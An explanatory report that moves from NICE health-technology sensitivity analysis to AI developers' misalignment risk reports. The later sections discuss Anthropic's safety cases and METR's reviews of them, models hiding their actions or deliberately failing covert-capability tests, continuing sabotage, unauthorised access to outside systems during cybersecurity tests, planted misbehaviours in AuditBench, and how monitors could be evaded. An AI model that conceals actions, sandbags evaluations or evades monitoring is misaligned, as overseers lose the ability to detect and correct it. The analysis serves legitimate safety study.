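| Model structure | Reasons and evidence for each assumption, and results under a representative range of plausible alternatives |
| Sources of data | Repeat analyses with other plausible sources, or without a doubtful study |
| Chance of a wrong decision | The probability that the treatment is cost-effective at £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, and the probability that it is not |

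Scenario analyses should generally be probabilistic too. If a company presents one survival model that assumes the benefit lasts and another that assumes it stops, the company should run a full simulation for each. It can use single values instead if it justifies doing so, for example because there are too many scenarios to simulate.

Analysts can use formal expert elicitation when they have too little data to support a distribution. The manual suggests this for very rare conditions and innovative technologies, where it may be hard to say which values are plausible.

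The manual suggests showing results as acceptability curves and, when there are only two options, as scatter plots. The curves should include a "frontier", which marks the option with the highest expected net benefit at each price per QALY and gives the probability that this option is cost-effective. Without it, a reader might choose the option most likely to be best even though another has a better average result.

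Tornado diagrams are optional. The manual says one-at-a-time and best- or worst-case analyses help to identify the important inputs but become less useful for showing combined uncertainty as the number of inputs grows. It also allows threshold analysis for influential inputs that are highly uncertain. The analyst should then report how far the best estimate is from the value that would change the decision. The manual rules out this method for an input that is highly correlated with other influential ones, as the two generators' failure probabilities were in the earlier plant example.

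The analyst also has to point out uncertainties that further evidence or expert advice is unlikely to reduce. This helps the committee decide whether waiting for more data would be useful.

### How uncertainty affects the decision

Committees are normally more cautious when the evidence is less certain. They also want more certainty when a treatment would have a large effect on NHS resources, because a mistake would do more harm to other patients. A cheap drug for a common disease may therefore need better evidence than an expensive one for a few hundred people, even if their costs per QALY are the same.

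Committees can accept more uncertainty for rare diseases, for treatments used mainly in children and for innovative or complex technologies, because good evidence is harder to produce in these cases. They should be wary of doing so if the company could reasonably have produced better evidence, for example by running a stronger trial.

When more data could settle the question, the committee can recommend a medicine with managed access. The NHS then pays a temporary price for it from a dedicated fund while the company or the health service collects evidence. The medicine must have a plausible chance of being cost-effective at the agreed price. The committee must also expect new evidence that could support a recommendation, and collecting that evidence within five years must be feasible.

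The drug in the survival example would be a reasonable candidate for managed access. Its trial lasted three years, and it cost less than £35,000 per QALY if its effect lasted more than 4.2 years, or less than £25,000 if the effect lasted more than about 8. Five more years of follow-up would be enough to check the first threshold and almost enough to check the second. If the result had depended on survival after 20 years, managed access could not have settled it.

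A group that includes NICE, the NHS and the company oversees the data collection, and NICE may review progress midway. When the managed access period ends, the medicine goes through a new appraisal, and the committee cannot grant a second period. If the committee refuses the medicine, new patients can no longer get it on the NHS. NICE also withdraws its guidance if the company does not submit evidence for the new appraisal. These rules make it harder for a temporary approval to become permanent by default, but they cannot ensure that the data will be good enough to support a decision.

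### Alzheimer's drugs: from analysis to decision

NICE's 2006 appraisal of drugs for Alzheimer's disease shows how a committee used these analyses. It covered memantine and three drugs of a different class: donepezil, galantamine and rivastigmine. The figures below are for those three. A team at the University of Southampton modelled patients' progress over five years and ran both one-at-a-time and probabilistic analyses. After hearing from clinicians and patients, the committee asked NICE's staff to revise the model and run further sensitivity analyses. The table gives the results that Andronis and colleagues quote from the guidance.

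| Analysis | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|
| All patients, with a small quality-of-life benefit for carers | £36,000 to £50,000 |
| The same, with an effect on behavioural symptoms | £31,000 to £43,000 |
| Moderate disease only | £23,000 to £35,000 |
| Mild disease only | £56,000 to £72,000 |

The acceptable range was then £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. Including behavioural symptoms lowered the cost per QALY by £5,000 to £7,000, but it was still above £30,000 for patients as a whole. The difference between moderate and mild disease was much larger. NICE recommended the three drugs for moderate disease but not for mild disease.

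None of these ranges has a probability. The range for the two subgroups, for example, comes from the choice of drug and how benefits to carers are treated. The analyses that mattered most changed what the model counted and which patients it covered, so simulating the original model would not have produced them.

Eisai, which developed donepezil, took NICE to court because NICE had given it only a read-only copy of the model. In 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled that fairness required NICE to provide a version the company could run. A company with a read-only model can check the formulas, but it can't easily find out which assumptions the result depends on. In 2011, after reviewing new evidence and a new model, NICE recommended the three drugs for mild disease too. Nothing in the earlier range of £56,000 to £72,000 suggested that this was likely.

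### The 2009 audit

Andronis and colleagues examined how well analysts carried out the required sensitivity analyses. They read the reports that independent academic teams had written for NICE in the 15 most recent appraisals comparing several technologies, and the guidance that followed. They also reanalysed interviews conducted with 28 committee members in 2003 and 2004. They did not have access to the models.

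| Feature | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| One-at-a-time analysis | 15 of 15 |
| Tornado diagram | 1 of 15 |
| Probabilistic sensitivity analysis | 13 of 15 |
| Acceptability curve | 12 of those 13 |
| Clear explanation for the choice of distributions | 1 of those 13 |
| Explicit treatment of correlations | 1 of those 13 |
| Value-of-information analysis | 2 of those 13 |

The reports often explained their ranges for one-at-a-time analysis poorly. For at least some cost inputs, eight reports gave no clear basis for the range and seven used arbitrary percentages. The teams also chose different distributions for similar inputs. For costs, five reports used lognormal distributions, four used gamma distributions and four used normal distributions, which allow negative values.

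Andronis and colleagues thought that the choice of distribution probably mattered little in many cases. Ignoring correlations is potentially more serious. In the earlier example of two death rates, it made a beneficial drug appear harmful in about 11% of the runs. The teams that left these gaps had no product to sell, so commercial bias probably doesn't explain them. They worked to tight deadlines, and their results did not visibly depend on whether they had justified a distribution.

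The guidance documents gave little sign that the probabilistic results had influenced decisions. Every sensitivity analysis explicitly mentioned in a committee's reasoning was deterministic, meaning that it used chosen values instead of distributions. Committees used these analyses to find the assumptions that mattered and to look for patient groups for whom a treatment was better value. Only two of the 15 documents gave a range of results in the section on the committee's reasoning, and both ranges came from deterministic analyses.

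Two documents cited uncertainty as a reason for refusal. In one, on the cholesterol drug ezetimibe, the committee rejected one use of the drug with a statin partly because the range of costs per QALY was uncertain. In another comparison, the combination cost less than £4,600 per QALY whatever the patient's age, sex or history of heart disease, so uncertainty did not count against the drug in every use.

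Guidance documents imperfectly record what committee members thought, because NICE's staff draft them afterwards. The interviews showed more support for probabilistic analysis but also confusion about it. Only 11 of the 28 members discussed uncertainty, and these included all six health economists, statisticians and other methodologists. One member said, "I don't think anybody quite knows how to handle cost-effectiveness acceptability curves". Most of the interviews took place before the 2004 requirement, so members may since have become more familiar with the method.

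The audit's recommendations were mostly about justification. Analysts should explain where each range and distribution comes from, include all the important inputs and allow for expected correlations. Reporting checklists cover some of the same information. The best known in health economics, the Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards (CHEERS), has 28 items in its 2022 version, including items on how analysts assessed uncertainty and how it affects their findings. A reviewer can use such a list to spot a missing explanation, but still has to judge whether a range is wide enough.

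### Later evidence, and a different approach in South Korea

A later review, *Benefits of probabilistic sensitivity analysis* (Adalsteinsson and Toumi, 2013), compared 31 NICE decisions with the reported probability that each treatment was cost-effective. It excluded most of the documents it found because they gave no such probability. NICE recommended 17 of the 21 treatments with a probability of 40% or more, and refused most of those with a lower probability. The review concluded that committees seemed to want a probability of at least 40%.

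The evidence for a cut-off probability is weak. The reports calculated the probabilities at different prices per QALY, and the review ranked each treatment by the lowest price reported. One eye treatment had a 17% chance of being cost-effective at £20,000 per QALY and a 58% chance at £30,000, so the choice of price could put it on either side of a cut-off. NICE also refused a leukaemia drug with an 81% chance of being cost-effective. A treatment with a low average cost per QALY will usually have a high probability of being cost-effective, so committees that looked only at the average would produce much the same pattern. Adalsteinsson and Toumi did not test for this statistically, and they found that the reports did not discuss how widely the results were spread.

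South Korea relied more on deterministic analysis. Its guidelines required companies to vary every uncertain input but only encouraged them to run a probabilistic analysis. *How Sensitive is Sensitivity Analysis?* (Bae, Lee and Bae, 2022) reviewed 50 company submissions from 2014 to 2018. Of these, 49 varied inputs one at a time, only two varied two inputs together, and 18 included a probabilistic analysis. The Korean committee therefore usually had no estimate of the combined uncertainty.

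The submissions tested 679 changes to input values. The ranges were arbitrary in 48% of tests, came from other sources in 38% and were 95% confidence intervals in 14%. About half of the submissions did not vary the treatment's relative effectiveness. Changing the method of projecting results beyond the trial typically moved the cost per QALY by about 12%. An earlier study with hypothetical data had found a 46% change. Bae and colleagues suspected that companies had not tested a wide enough range.

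They also describe a possible motive for companies to understate uncertainty. In their experience, the Korean committee responded to large uncertainty by requesting more data or giving a negative opinion. NICE's caution about uncertain evidence creates a similar incentive. Managed access may weaken this incentive, because a company can admit to an uncertainty that more data could resolve and still get its medicine to patients.

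NICE's requirement probably made probabilistic analysis more common, since 13 of the 15 British reports included one. But the two reviews covered different years, and one covered work by academics while the other covered work by companies. Unexplained ranges were common in both reviews, so requiring analysts to run a simulation does not seem to be enough to make them justify its inputs.

### Has the analysis become a formality?

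A critic could conclude from the audits that analysts run thousands of simulations mainly to satisfy a rule. Analysts seldom justify the distributions, and committees rarely mention the results when they explain a decision.

Committees may be right to give the spread little weight. Andronis and colleagues describe an argument from health economics that a committee should decide on the average alone, because refusing a treatment whose average cost per QALY is below the limit is expected to lose health, however uncertain the estimate is. On this view, a probabilistic analysis is still needed to calculate the average correctly and to decide whether to pay for research. However, only two of the 15 audited reports estimated the value of research.

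One interviewed committee member disagreed with deciding on the average alone. The member considered two treatments, one averaging £28,000 per QALY that could cost anything from £12,000 to £60,000, and another averaging £31,000 that almost certainly cost between £28,000 and £33,000, and thought the second might be the smaller risk. Under a £30,000 limit, the average alone would favour the first. The member's caution makes sense if an approval is hard to reverse or would discourage further trials, because the health service might then be stuck paying £60,000 per QALY. If the NHS can fund the first treatment temporarily while collecting data, there is much less reason to refuse it.

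The criticism is harder to answer when it concerns the inputs. Even a committee that uses only the average result depends on the input distributions, because they determine that average in a nonlinear model. If nobody has justified the distributions or considered how the inputs are related, the probabilistic estimate may be no better than the single-value estimate it replaced.

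## How AI developers report misalignment risk, and what reviewers found

Nuclear and health regulators compare a calculated number with a published one, but AI developers have no such pair for misalignment risk. Anthropic, the first leading AI company to publish a safety case on the subject, rates the risk in words such as "very low". Under its own policy, Anthropic also judges whether that risk is justified.

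### Five ratings

Anthropic's pilot report of October 2025 took six months. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) described gathering information from hundreds of people for a 60-page document about nine pathways to catastrophic harm. The work showed that without monitoring, the models could already "do a lot of quite scary things", so the company could not rely on the simplest safety argument, that a model is too weak to do serious damage. Two colleagues reviewed the report, as did METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the redacted and the unredacted drafts.

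The next report came about because Anthropic was finding it harder to judge whether a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Its policy required a case about misalignment for any model that had. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised a report on sabotage for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it published one in February 2026. Two weeks later it rewrote the policy to require Risk Reports covering all its deployed models.

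| Published | Main models covered | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| February 2026 | All deployed models | Very low |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model, "Model 2" | Low |

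None of these ratings is a number, although the policy page describes Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk". Before the April rating, Anthropic had seen Mythos Preview take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and earlier versions of the model had, in rare cases, actively hidden what they were doing. The company thought this raised the risk, but not enough to move the rating to the next word on the scale. A reader can't tell whether the risk had risen by a tenth or by a factor of five.

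### How the August report divides the risk

In the August 2026 report, Anthropic defines misalignment risk as the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations in its models, after accounting for safeguards. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it, for example as unethical or illegal. Honest mistakes and careless code do not count.

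The company first separates misalignment that someone engineered from misalignment that emerged by itself. It then divides the second kind by whether the harm would come through one of eight listed pathways, which include sabotaging safety research, planting flaws that help a later model, escaping the company's control, and interfering with other AI developers or governments.

Within the eight pathways there are three kinds of misalignment. Known misalignment is the kind that Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown pervasive misalignment would show up across a wide range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind:

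risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm left unmitigated

The ratings for these factors are also words.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Fraction unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has observed it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, for probability and harm combined | (see left) | Low |

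In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the formula is true by definition, and he doubts that anyone can measure its terms. The formula still helps a critic say which factor looks wrong. For example, the rating for pervasive misalignment depends almost entirely on the first factor, because the harm has no rating and the safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to work. If the first factor's "very low" rating is off by a factor of 20, the risk estimate is off by about as much.

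Mowshowitz disputes the third factor in the same row. He argues that if a model is pervasively misaligned and nobody knows it, detection has already failed, and the company is unlikely to have mitigated a problem it did not detect. This is a sound objection to any estimate based on how well the safeguards work in general, because the formula requires the fraction of harm that would get through when testing has missed the problem. Safeguards are probably worse in that case than on average.

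The list of eight pathways may also be incomplete. Anthropic's Claim 7 is that its threat modelling is sufficient, which amounts to claiming that the pathways it left out add little risk. Mowshowitz compares the list to test questions the student has already seen. The company considered each pathway and prepared for it, so its success with those eight is weak evidence that it would handle a ninth.

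### Why the rating rose

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic as saying that its arguments still supported a rating of "very low" in August. The company chose "low" instead because its uncertainty had increased. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents and had less confidence in its evaluations because they no longer captured gains in capability.

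The higher rating therefore reflects less trust in the argument as a whole, and no single factor in the formula accounts for it. Greater uncertainty can raise a nuclear plant's mean core damage frequency in the same way. But Anthropic defines risk as an expected value, which should already allow for the chance that its arguments are wrong. If the company had to raise its estimate afterwards to account for uncertainty, "very low" was probably closer to a best guess than to a mean. The earlier ratings of "very low" may have had the same fault.

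Mowshowitz points out another reason the total risk could not have stayed at "very low". Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and a sum of risks cannot be smaller than its largest part. Numerical estimates would have made this obvious.

How much the models had improved was uncertain. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on a general capability index, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. He suspects the general index understates Model 2's capability because Anthropic built the model for internal work. The substitution test seems more relevant to a risk that arises through research inside the company.

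### The assumption that many claims share

Claim 1 in the August report is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. Several later claims depend on it. The fact that Anthropic saw no severe misalignment in earlier models is reassuring only if it would have noticed any, and a clean alignment assessment of the current models is reassuring only if they could not fool the assessors. Monitoring reduces harm only if the models cannot evade it.

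A model that was good at hiding would defeat all of these seemingly separate lines of evidence, much as contaminated fuel stops every generator in a plant. In the report's section on the future, Anthropic acknowledges that if Claim 1 is false, many of the other claims fail.

This is an informal one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis, and Claim 1 may be what the nuclear guide calls a key assumption. However, Anthropic does not give a separate overall rating for the case where Claim 1 is false, so readers can tell that the conclusion would get worse but not whether it would become unacceptable.

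The evidence for Claim 1 comes largely from tests of skills that concealment would require, such as reasoning without writing the steps down or disguising an action. The models do badly on these tests, but a model that was very good at concealment and recognised the tests might do badly on purpose. Anthropic lists as limitations that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and may recognise tests more often. Mowshowitz finds the evidence weaker than Anthropic does, but still thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now.

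The argument about monitoring has a similar weak point. Anthropic reasons that a model would need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, that many of them would happen where the company monitors, that monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then act. Repeated attempts make detection much more likely if the chances of catching each one are independent. A monitor that catches one attempt in ten would then have an 88% chance of catching at least one of twenty. But if all the attempts involve a type of behaviour that the monitor cannot recognise, it will miss all twenty.

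Safeguards can also be missing where everyone assumes they are running. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons requests did not cover its contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. According to Mowshowitz, the August report also disclosed a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. The filter gap concerns misuse rather than misalignment, but both cases are relevant to estimating the fraction of harm left unmitigated. An estimate of that fraction based on a filter's test performance is too low if the filter does not cover some of the traffic.

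Anthropic had Claude review the August assessment and published the review. The review included a concern, which Mowshowitz shares, that training may have taught the models to do well on the alignment assessment itself. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this. But a model is an odd choice to review a report on whether models like it are trustworthy, and its approval would have been much weaker evidence than its criticism.

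### The Opus 4.6 review and an incident nobody had noticed

METR reviewed the 11 February and 3 March 2026 versions of the Opus 4.6 report. For its second review, METR (2026) drew on public evidence and on material that Anthropic had not published, including five passages missing from the public version. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions.

METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but found some of the supporting subclaims weak. Its confidence came partly from the weeks of public use that had already passed without a serious incident. This evidence does not depend on Anthropic's arguments, but it was not available when the company decided to release the model, so it could not have supported that decision. Serious incidents could also have occurred without anyone noticing.

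Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the real internet. One incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and happened in January 2026, before Anthropic and METR published their assessments of that model. Nobody noticed it until Anthropic found it in August.

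The incident is weak evidence that Opus 4.6 was misaligned, because the model had been told that its targets were not real. It is much stronger evidence about how well Anthropic detects such incidents. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had overlooked another set of transcripts, from runs with internet access, which contained the fourth incident. It came across that set only while assembling material for METR. Mowshowitz points out that even the first scan happened only because of events at OpenAI, and asks whether Anthropic would notice a model behaving badly.

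Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million (2%), which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is a useful check on the method, but four is a small number, and a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. By the method used earlier for the generator, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate of Anthropic's search is 53%. All four incidents also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they are weaker evidence of how well the search would find other kinds of incidents.

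### Reviews of the company-wide reports

METR was more critical of the February Risk Report's section on automated research, which covers the risk that AI will speed up AI development more than people can manage. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion and criticised its rigour. Such a conclusion may still be true, but a safety case without adequate support fails because the developer bears the burden of proof.

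Reviewers of the August report had very different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. A reviewer who has only the report can find gaps in its argument but can't check whether the monitoring works as the company describes.

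METR had extensive access to unpublished data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible, since an early warning is supposed to come before the risk is high. A reviewer can therefore accept a developer's risk rating and still disagree about whether a commitment should have come into force.

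Anthropic also sets that threshold, and it changed the definition between the two Risk Reports. Mowshowitz doesn't much object to the new wording, but he expects that any leading company whose model crossed a line in a seemingly harmless way would move the line or find a way around it. American nuclear licensees also argue about their estimates, but they can't change the thresholds in Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission writes.

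Readers outside Anthropic can check little of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the review, explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose where redactions mattered. It also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions more of a problem, because another expert might have interpreted the evidence differently. Eisai won the right in court to run NICE's model, but nobody outside Anthropic has a comparable right to the evidence on its models.

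### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI puts more emphasis on controls. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes changes the company made after a research model gained limited internet access. That incident led OpenAI to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The company has introduced safety cases and now requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. It trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

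The 35-second response time is more useful than "low" in one respect, because OpenAI can test it as often as it likes. But it covers only the last step, after somebody has noticed that a model is misbehaving, and it doesn't measure how likely they are to notice. The reviews before each stage may be more important, since the pilot at Anthropic and the incidents at both companies involved models that could do harm before any public release.

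Google DeepMind has developed an argument from inability. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues used five tests of whether a model can evade oversight and eleven of how well it understands its own situation. They argued that a model that fails such tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming, and the models they tested showed no worrying level of either ability. This argument resembles Anthropic's Claim 1. Its advantage is that it doesn't require estimating the probability of a hidden goal, but it no longer works once models pass the tests, and it offers no replacement.

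These companies are hard to compare from their own documents, because each document addresses a somewhat different question. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* avoids this problem by assessing Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. It covers the risk of a rogue deployment, in which AI agents inside a company operate outside its control. Unlike the later assessment of Anthropic, it depended little on hidden evidence. METR said that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

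### What laws and voluntary commitments require

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company safety frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. The resulting rules call for risk assessments but let developers express the results much as they already do.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess several risks, including loss of control, and to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. The estimate may be a probability distribution or a word such as "moderate", so Anthropic's "low" is an acceptable format.

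When a company explains why it is going ahead with a model, the Code also requires it to justify accepting the risk, describe the safety margin it has allowed for uncertainty, and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The last requirement is close to a threshold analysis expressed in words. Anthropic's admission about Claim 1 is the sort of answer this requires, although a regulator could reasonably ask how strong a model's covert capabilities would have to be to change the company's decision.

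SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from using models internally. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This includes incidents in which a model evades its developer's control. The risk only has to be "foreseeable and material", and the law doesn't set a probability at which it becomes unacceptable or a method for estimating the risk's probability.

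The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and adds outside auditors. According to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedures, but needs an outside standard to judge whether those procedures are good enough. The minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

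## A worked sensitivity analysis of misalignment risk after a clean audit

All the numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose a developer has audited a new model and found no severe misalignment. It wants to know whether the probability that the model causes a catastrophe while in use is below a limit of 100 in a million. As in Anthropic's August report, the calculation multiplies the probability of misalignment by the harm it would do and by the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to stop.

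| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of severe misalignment | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.3 |
| Chance that the audit detects it | 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Chance of a false alarm about an aligned model | 0.05 | Fixed |
| Chance that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe if nothing stops it | 0.01 | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Fraction of that harm left unmitigated | 0.3 | 0.1 to 1 |

### The central estimate

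At the central values, 500 of every 10,000 models like this one would be misaligned, and the audit would miss 150 of them. Of the 9,500 aligned models, 9,025 would pass. A model that passes therefore has a 150 in 9,175 chance of being misaligned, or about 1.6%.

P(misaligned | clean audit) = (0.05 × 0.3) / (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.95) = 0.0163

Risk = 0.0163 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.000049

The risk is 49 in a million, about half the limit. Without the audit, the probability of misalignment would still be 5% and the risk would be 150 in a million. The model meets the limit only because of the audit, so the developer needs good evidence that the audit works.

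The developer also has to decide in advance what counts as a clean result. The UK AI Security Institute found no unprompted sabotage of research in any of the models it tested. But when it gave models work in which sabotage had already begun, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time. Mythos Preview passes an audit that counts only unprompted sabotage but may fail one that also counts continuing sabotage. The two audits have different detection and false-alarm rates, so the developer has to use the rates for the one it ran.

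The false-alarm rate can stay fixed because it has little effect here. Even if the audit wrongly flagged half of all aligned models, the risk after a clean result would be 92 in a million. The rate would have to exceed 54% to push the risk over the limit.

### One input at a time

The table is a tornado diagram in numbers, with each input's threshold in the last column.

| Input | Lowest risk (in a million) | Highest risk (in a million) | Risk exceeds 100 in a million if the input is |
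|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe if misaligned | 4.9 | 490 | above 0.020 |
| Prior probability of misalignment | 9.5 | 360 | above 0.10 |
| Fraction unmitigated | 16 | 160 | above 0.61 |
| Chance that the audit detects misalignment | 17 | 110 | below 0.38 |

Each input's threshold is within its range, so any of the four inputs could reverse the conclusion by itself. Smaller errors in two inputs can also reverse it when combined. For example, the risk is just over the limit if the chance of catastrophe is 0.0143 instead of 0.01 and the unmitigated fraction is 0.43 instead of 0.3, and few reviewers would object to either change.

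People who disagree about the prior need only settle whether it is above or below 10%. If it is below about 3.3%, the model would meet the limit without any audit, so the audit decides the matter only for people whose prior is between about 3.3% and 10%. Someone who starts at 20% should reject this model even after a clean audit, unless they think the audit is better than 70% or one of the other inputs is lower. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues much as someone with a prior below 3.3% would, that current alignment assessments aren't critical because models at the level of Mythos seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe on priors alone.

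The chance of catastrophe has the widest bar, but it is hard to study because nobody can release misaligned models to see how often they cause one. The developer can more easily measure how well its audit works, but a better audit has limited value. Even with a detection rate of 90%, the risk would be 165 in a million if the chance of catastrophe were at the top of its range.

### Published detection rates

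Researchers estimate detection rates by planting a behaviour in a model and counting how often an auditor finds it. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues gave an automated investigator 16 attempts at each of their 56 models with each set of tools. The investigator found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model. The rate rose to 58.0% with the most successful tool, which used another model to write varied passages for the audited model to continue.

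The best tool reached 86.6% on the easiest type of model, which was trained on synthetic documents and with the weaker training against confession. On the hardest type, trained on demonstrations and with the stronger training against confession, the tools averaged 22.2%, and none beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Putting these rates into the example, with everything else at its central value, gives the following results.

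| AuditBench result | Detection rate | Risk (in a million) | Prior at which the risk reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest models, best tool | 86.6% | 22 | 0.20 |
| All models, best tool | 58.0% | 68 | 0.072 |
| All models, conversation only | 35.5% | 103 | 0.048 |
| Hardest models, average across tools | 22.2% | 124 | 0.040 |

The model fails in the last two rows. A developer's audit could be better or worse than the one behind these figures. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5 on a small budget, while a developer can have people and stronger models work on an audit for weeks. On the other hand, the investigator could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. A real auditor with ten suspicions would still have to find out which was true. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than misalignment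 that emerges more diffusely.

AuditBench can't give a false-alarm rate, because every model in it had something to find. Anthropic's tests provide only a little evidence on this. In one, the auditors correctly cleared two benign models. In another, a brief manual review found concerning behaviour even in the four comparison models, though less than in the misaligned ones.

In its February report, Anthropic said its methods caught "at least the large majority" of the concerning behaviours it had studied, at least in weaker models. The clearest figure behind this comes from an automated audit, which found seven of ten behaviours researchers had given to models through written instructions. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 35% to 93%. This interval is close to the invented range of 30% to 90% and gives a risk between 11 and 105 in a million.

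Anthropic's auditors also identified four models that had become misaligned in a realistic version of the company's training, and three that had been trained to undermine the company but not to hide it. An earlier exercise used a model that researchers had worked hard to make difficult to audit. Anthropic counts the exercise as a success, although Sheshadri and colleagues report that one of the four teams did not find the model's hidden objective.

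Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reported that the audit had failed to detect a model that put bugs into code. Researchers had trained it to do this only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. Anthropic considers the miss consistent with its view that an audit may not detect behaviour that rarely or never occurs in the situations it covers. That describes the limitation fairly, but after a clean result, this is the kind of behaviour a developer most needs to know about.

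Pooling all these results into one detection rate would be a mistake, because most of the planted models were weaker than those developers now release, and some did nothing to conceal their behaviour. In the two exercises where researchers chose or trained the behaviour to be hard to find, the auditors succeeded once and failed once, which is compatible with almost any rate.

To replace the invented range, the developer should run its own audit on models planted with misalignment like the kind it is worried about. The auditors should not know which models are planted, and the set should include clean models to measure false alarms. If the auditors found 21 of 30 planted models, the 95% interval for the detection rate would be about 51% to 85%, and the risk would stay between 24 and 80 in a million. Uncertainty about the detection rate could then no longer reverse the conclusion on its own.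 This holds only if the real misalignment is about as hard to find as the planted kind. If the developer can't say which kind of planted model is the best guide, it should report a separate result for each kind, as in the table above.

### A model that evades the audit and the safeguards

The central estimate assumes that safeguards work as well against a misaligned model that passed the audit as against any other misaligned model. But the skills that help a model deceive auditors may also help it avoid monitoring. If every misaligned model that evades the audit also evades the safeguards, the unmitigated fraction is 1 and the central risk rises from 49 to 160 in a million. The audit would then have to detect 82% of misaligned models, instead of 38%, to keep the risk below the limit.

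An average figure for the safeguards can hide this problem. Suppose tests on all kinds of misaligned model show that the safeguards leave 30% of the harm unmitigated, and the audit misses 30% of misaligned models. The safeguards might stop all the harm from the models the audit catches and none of the harm from the models it misses. The average would still be 30%, but the calculation should use 100%, the figure for the models the audit misses.

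Even partial dependence can reverse the conclusion. Suppose some of the models that evade the audit also evade every safeguard, and the safeguards leave 30% of the harm from the rest. The risk reaches the limit when about 45% of the models that evade the audit also evade every safeguard.

Encouragingly, Anthropic's monitoring caught the planted model that passed its latest audit, so a model that evades one does not always evade the other. However, the researchers had not trained that model to obfuscate what it was doing, so this result shows little about a model that tries to hide from both. Anthropic's conclusions about alignment and monitoring both rely on tests of covert capabilities, which a model could fail on purpose.

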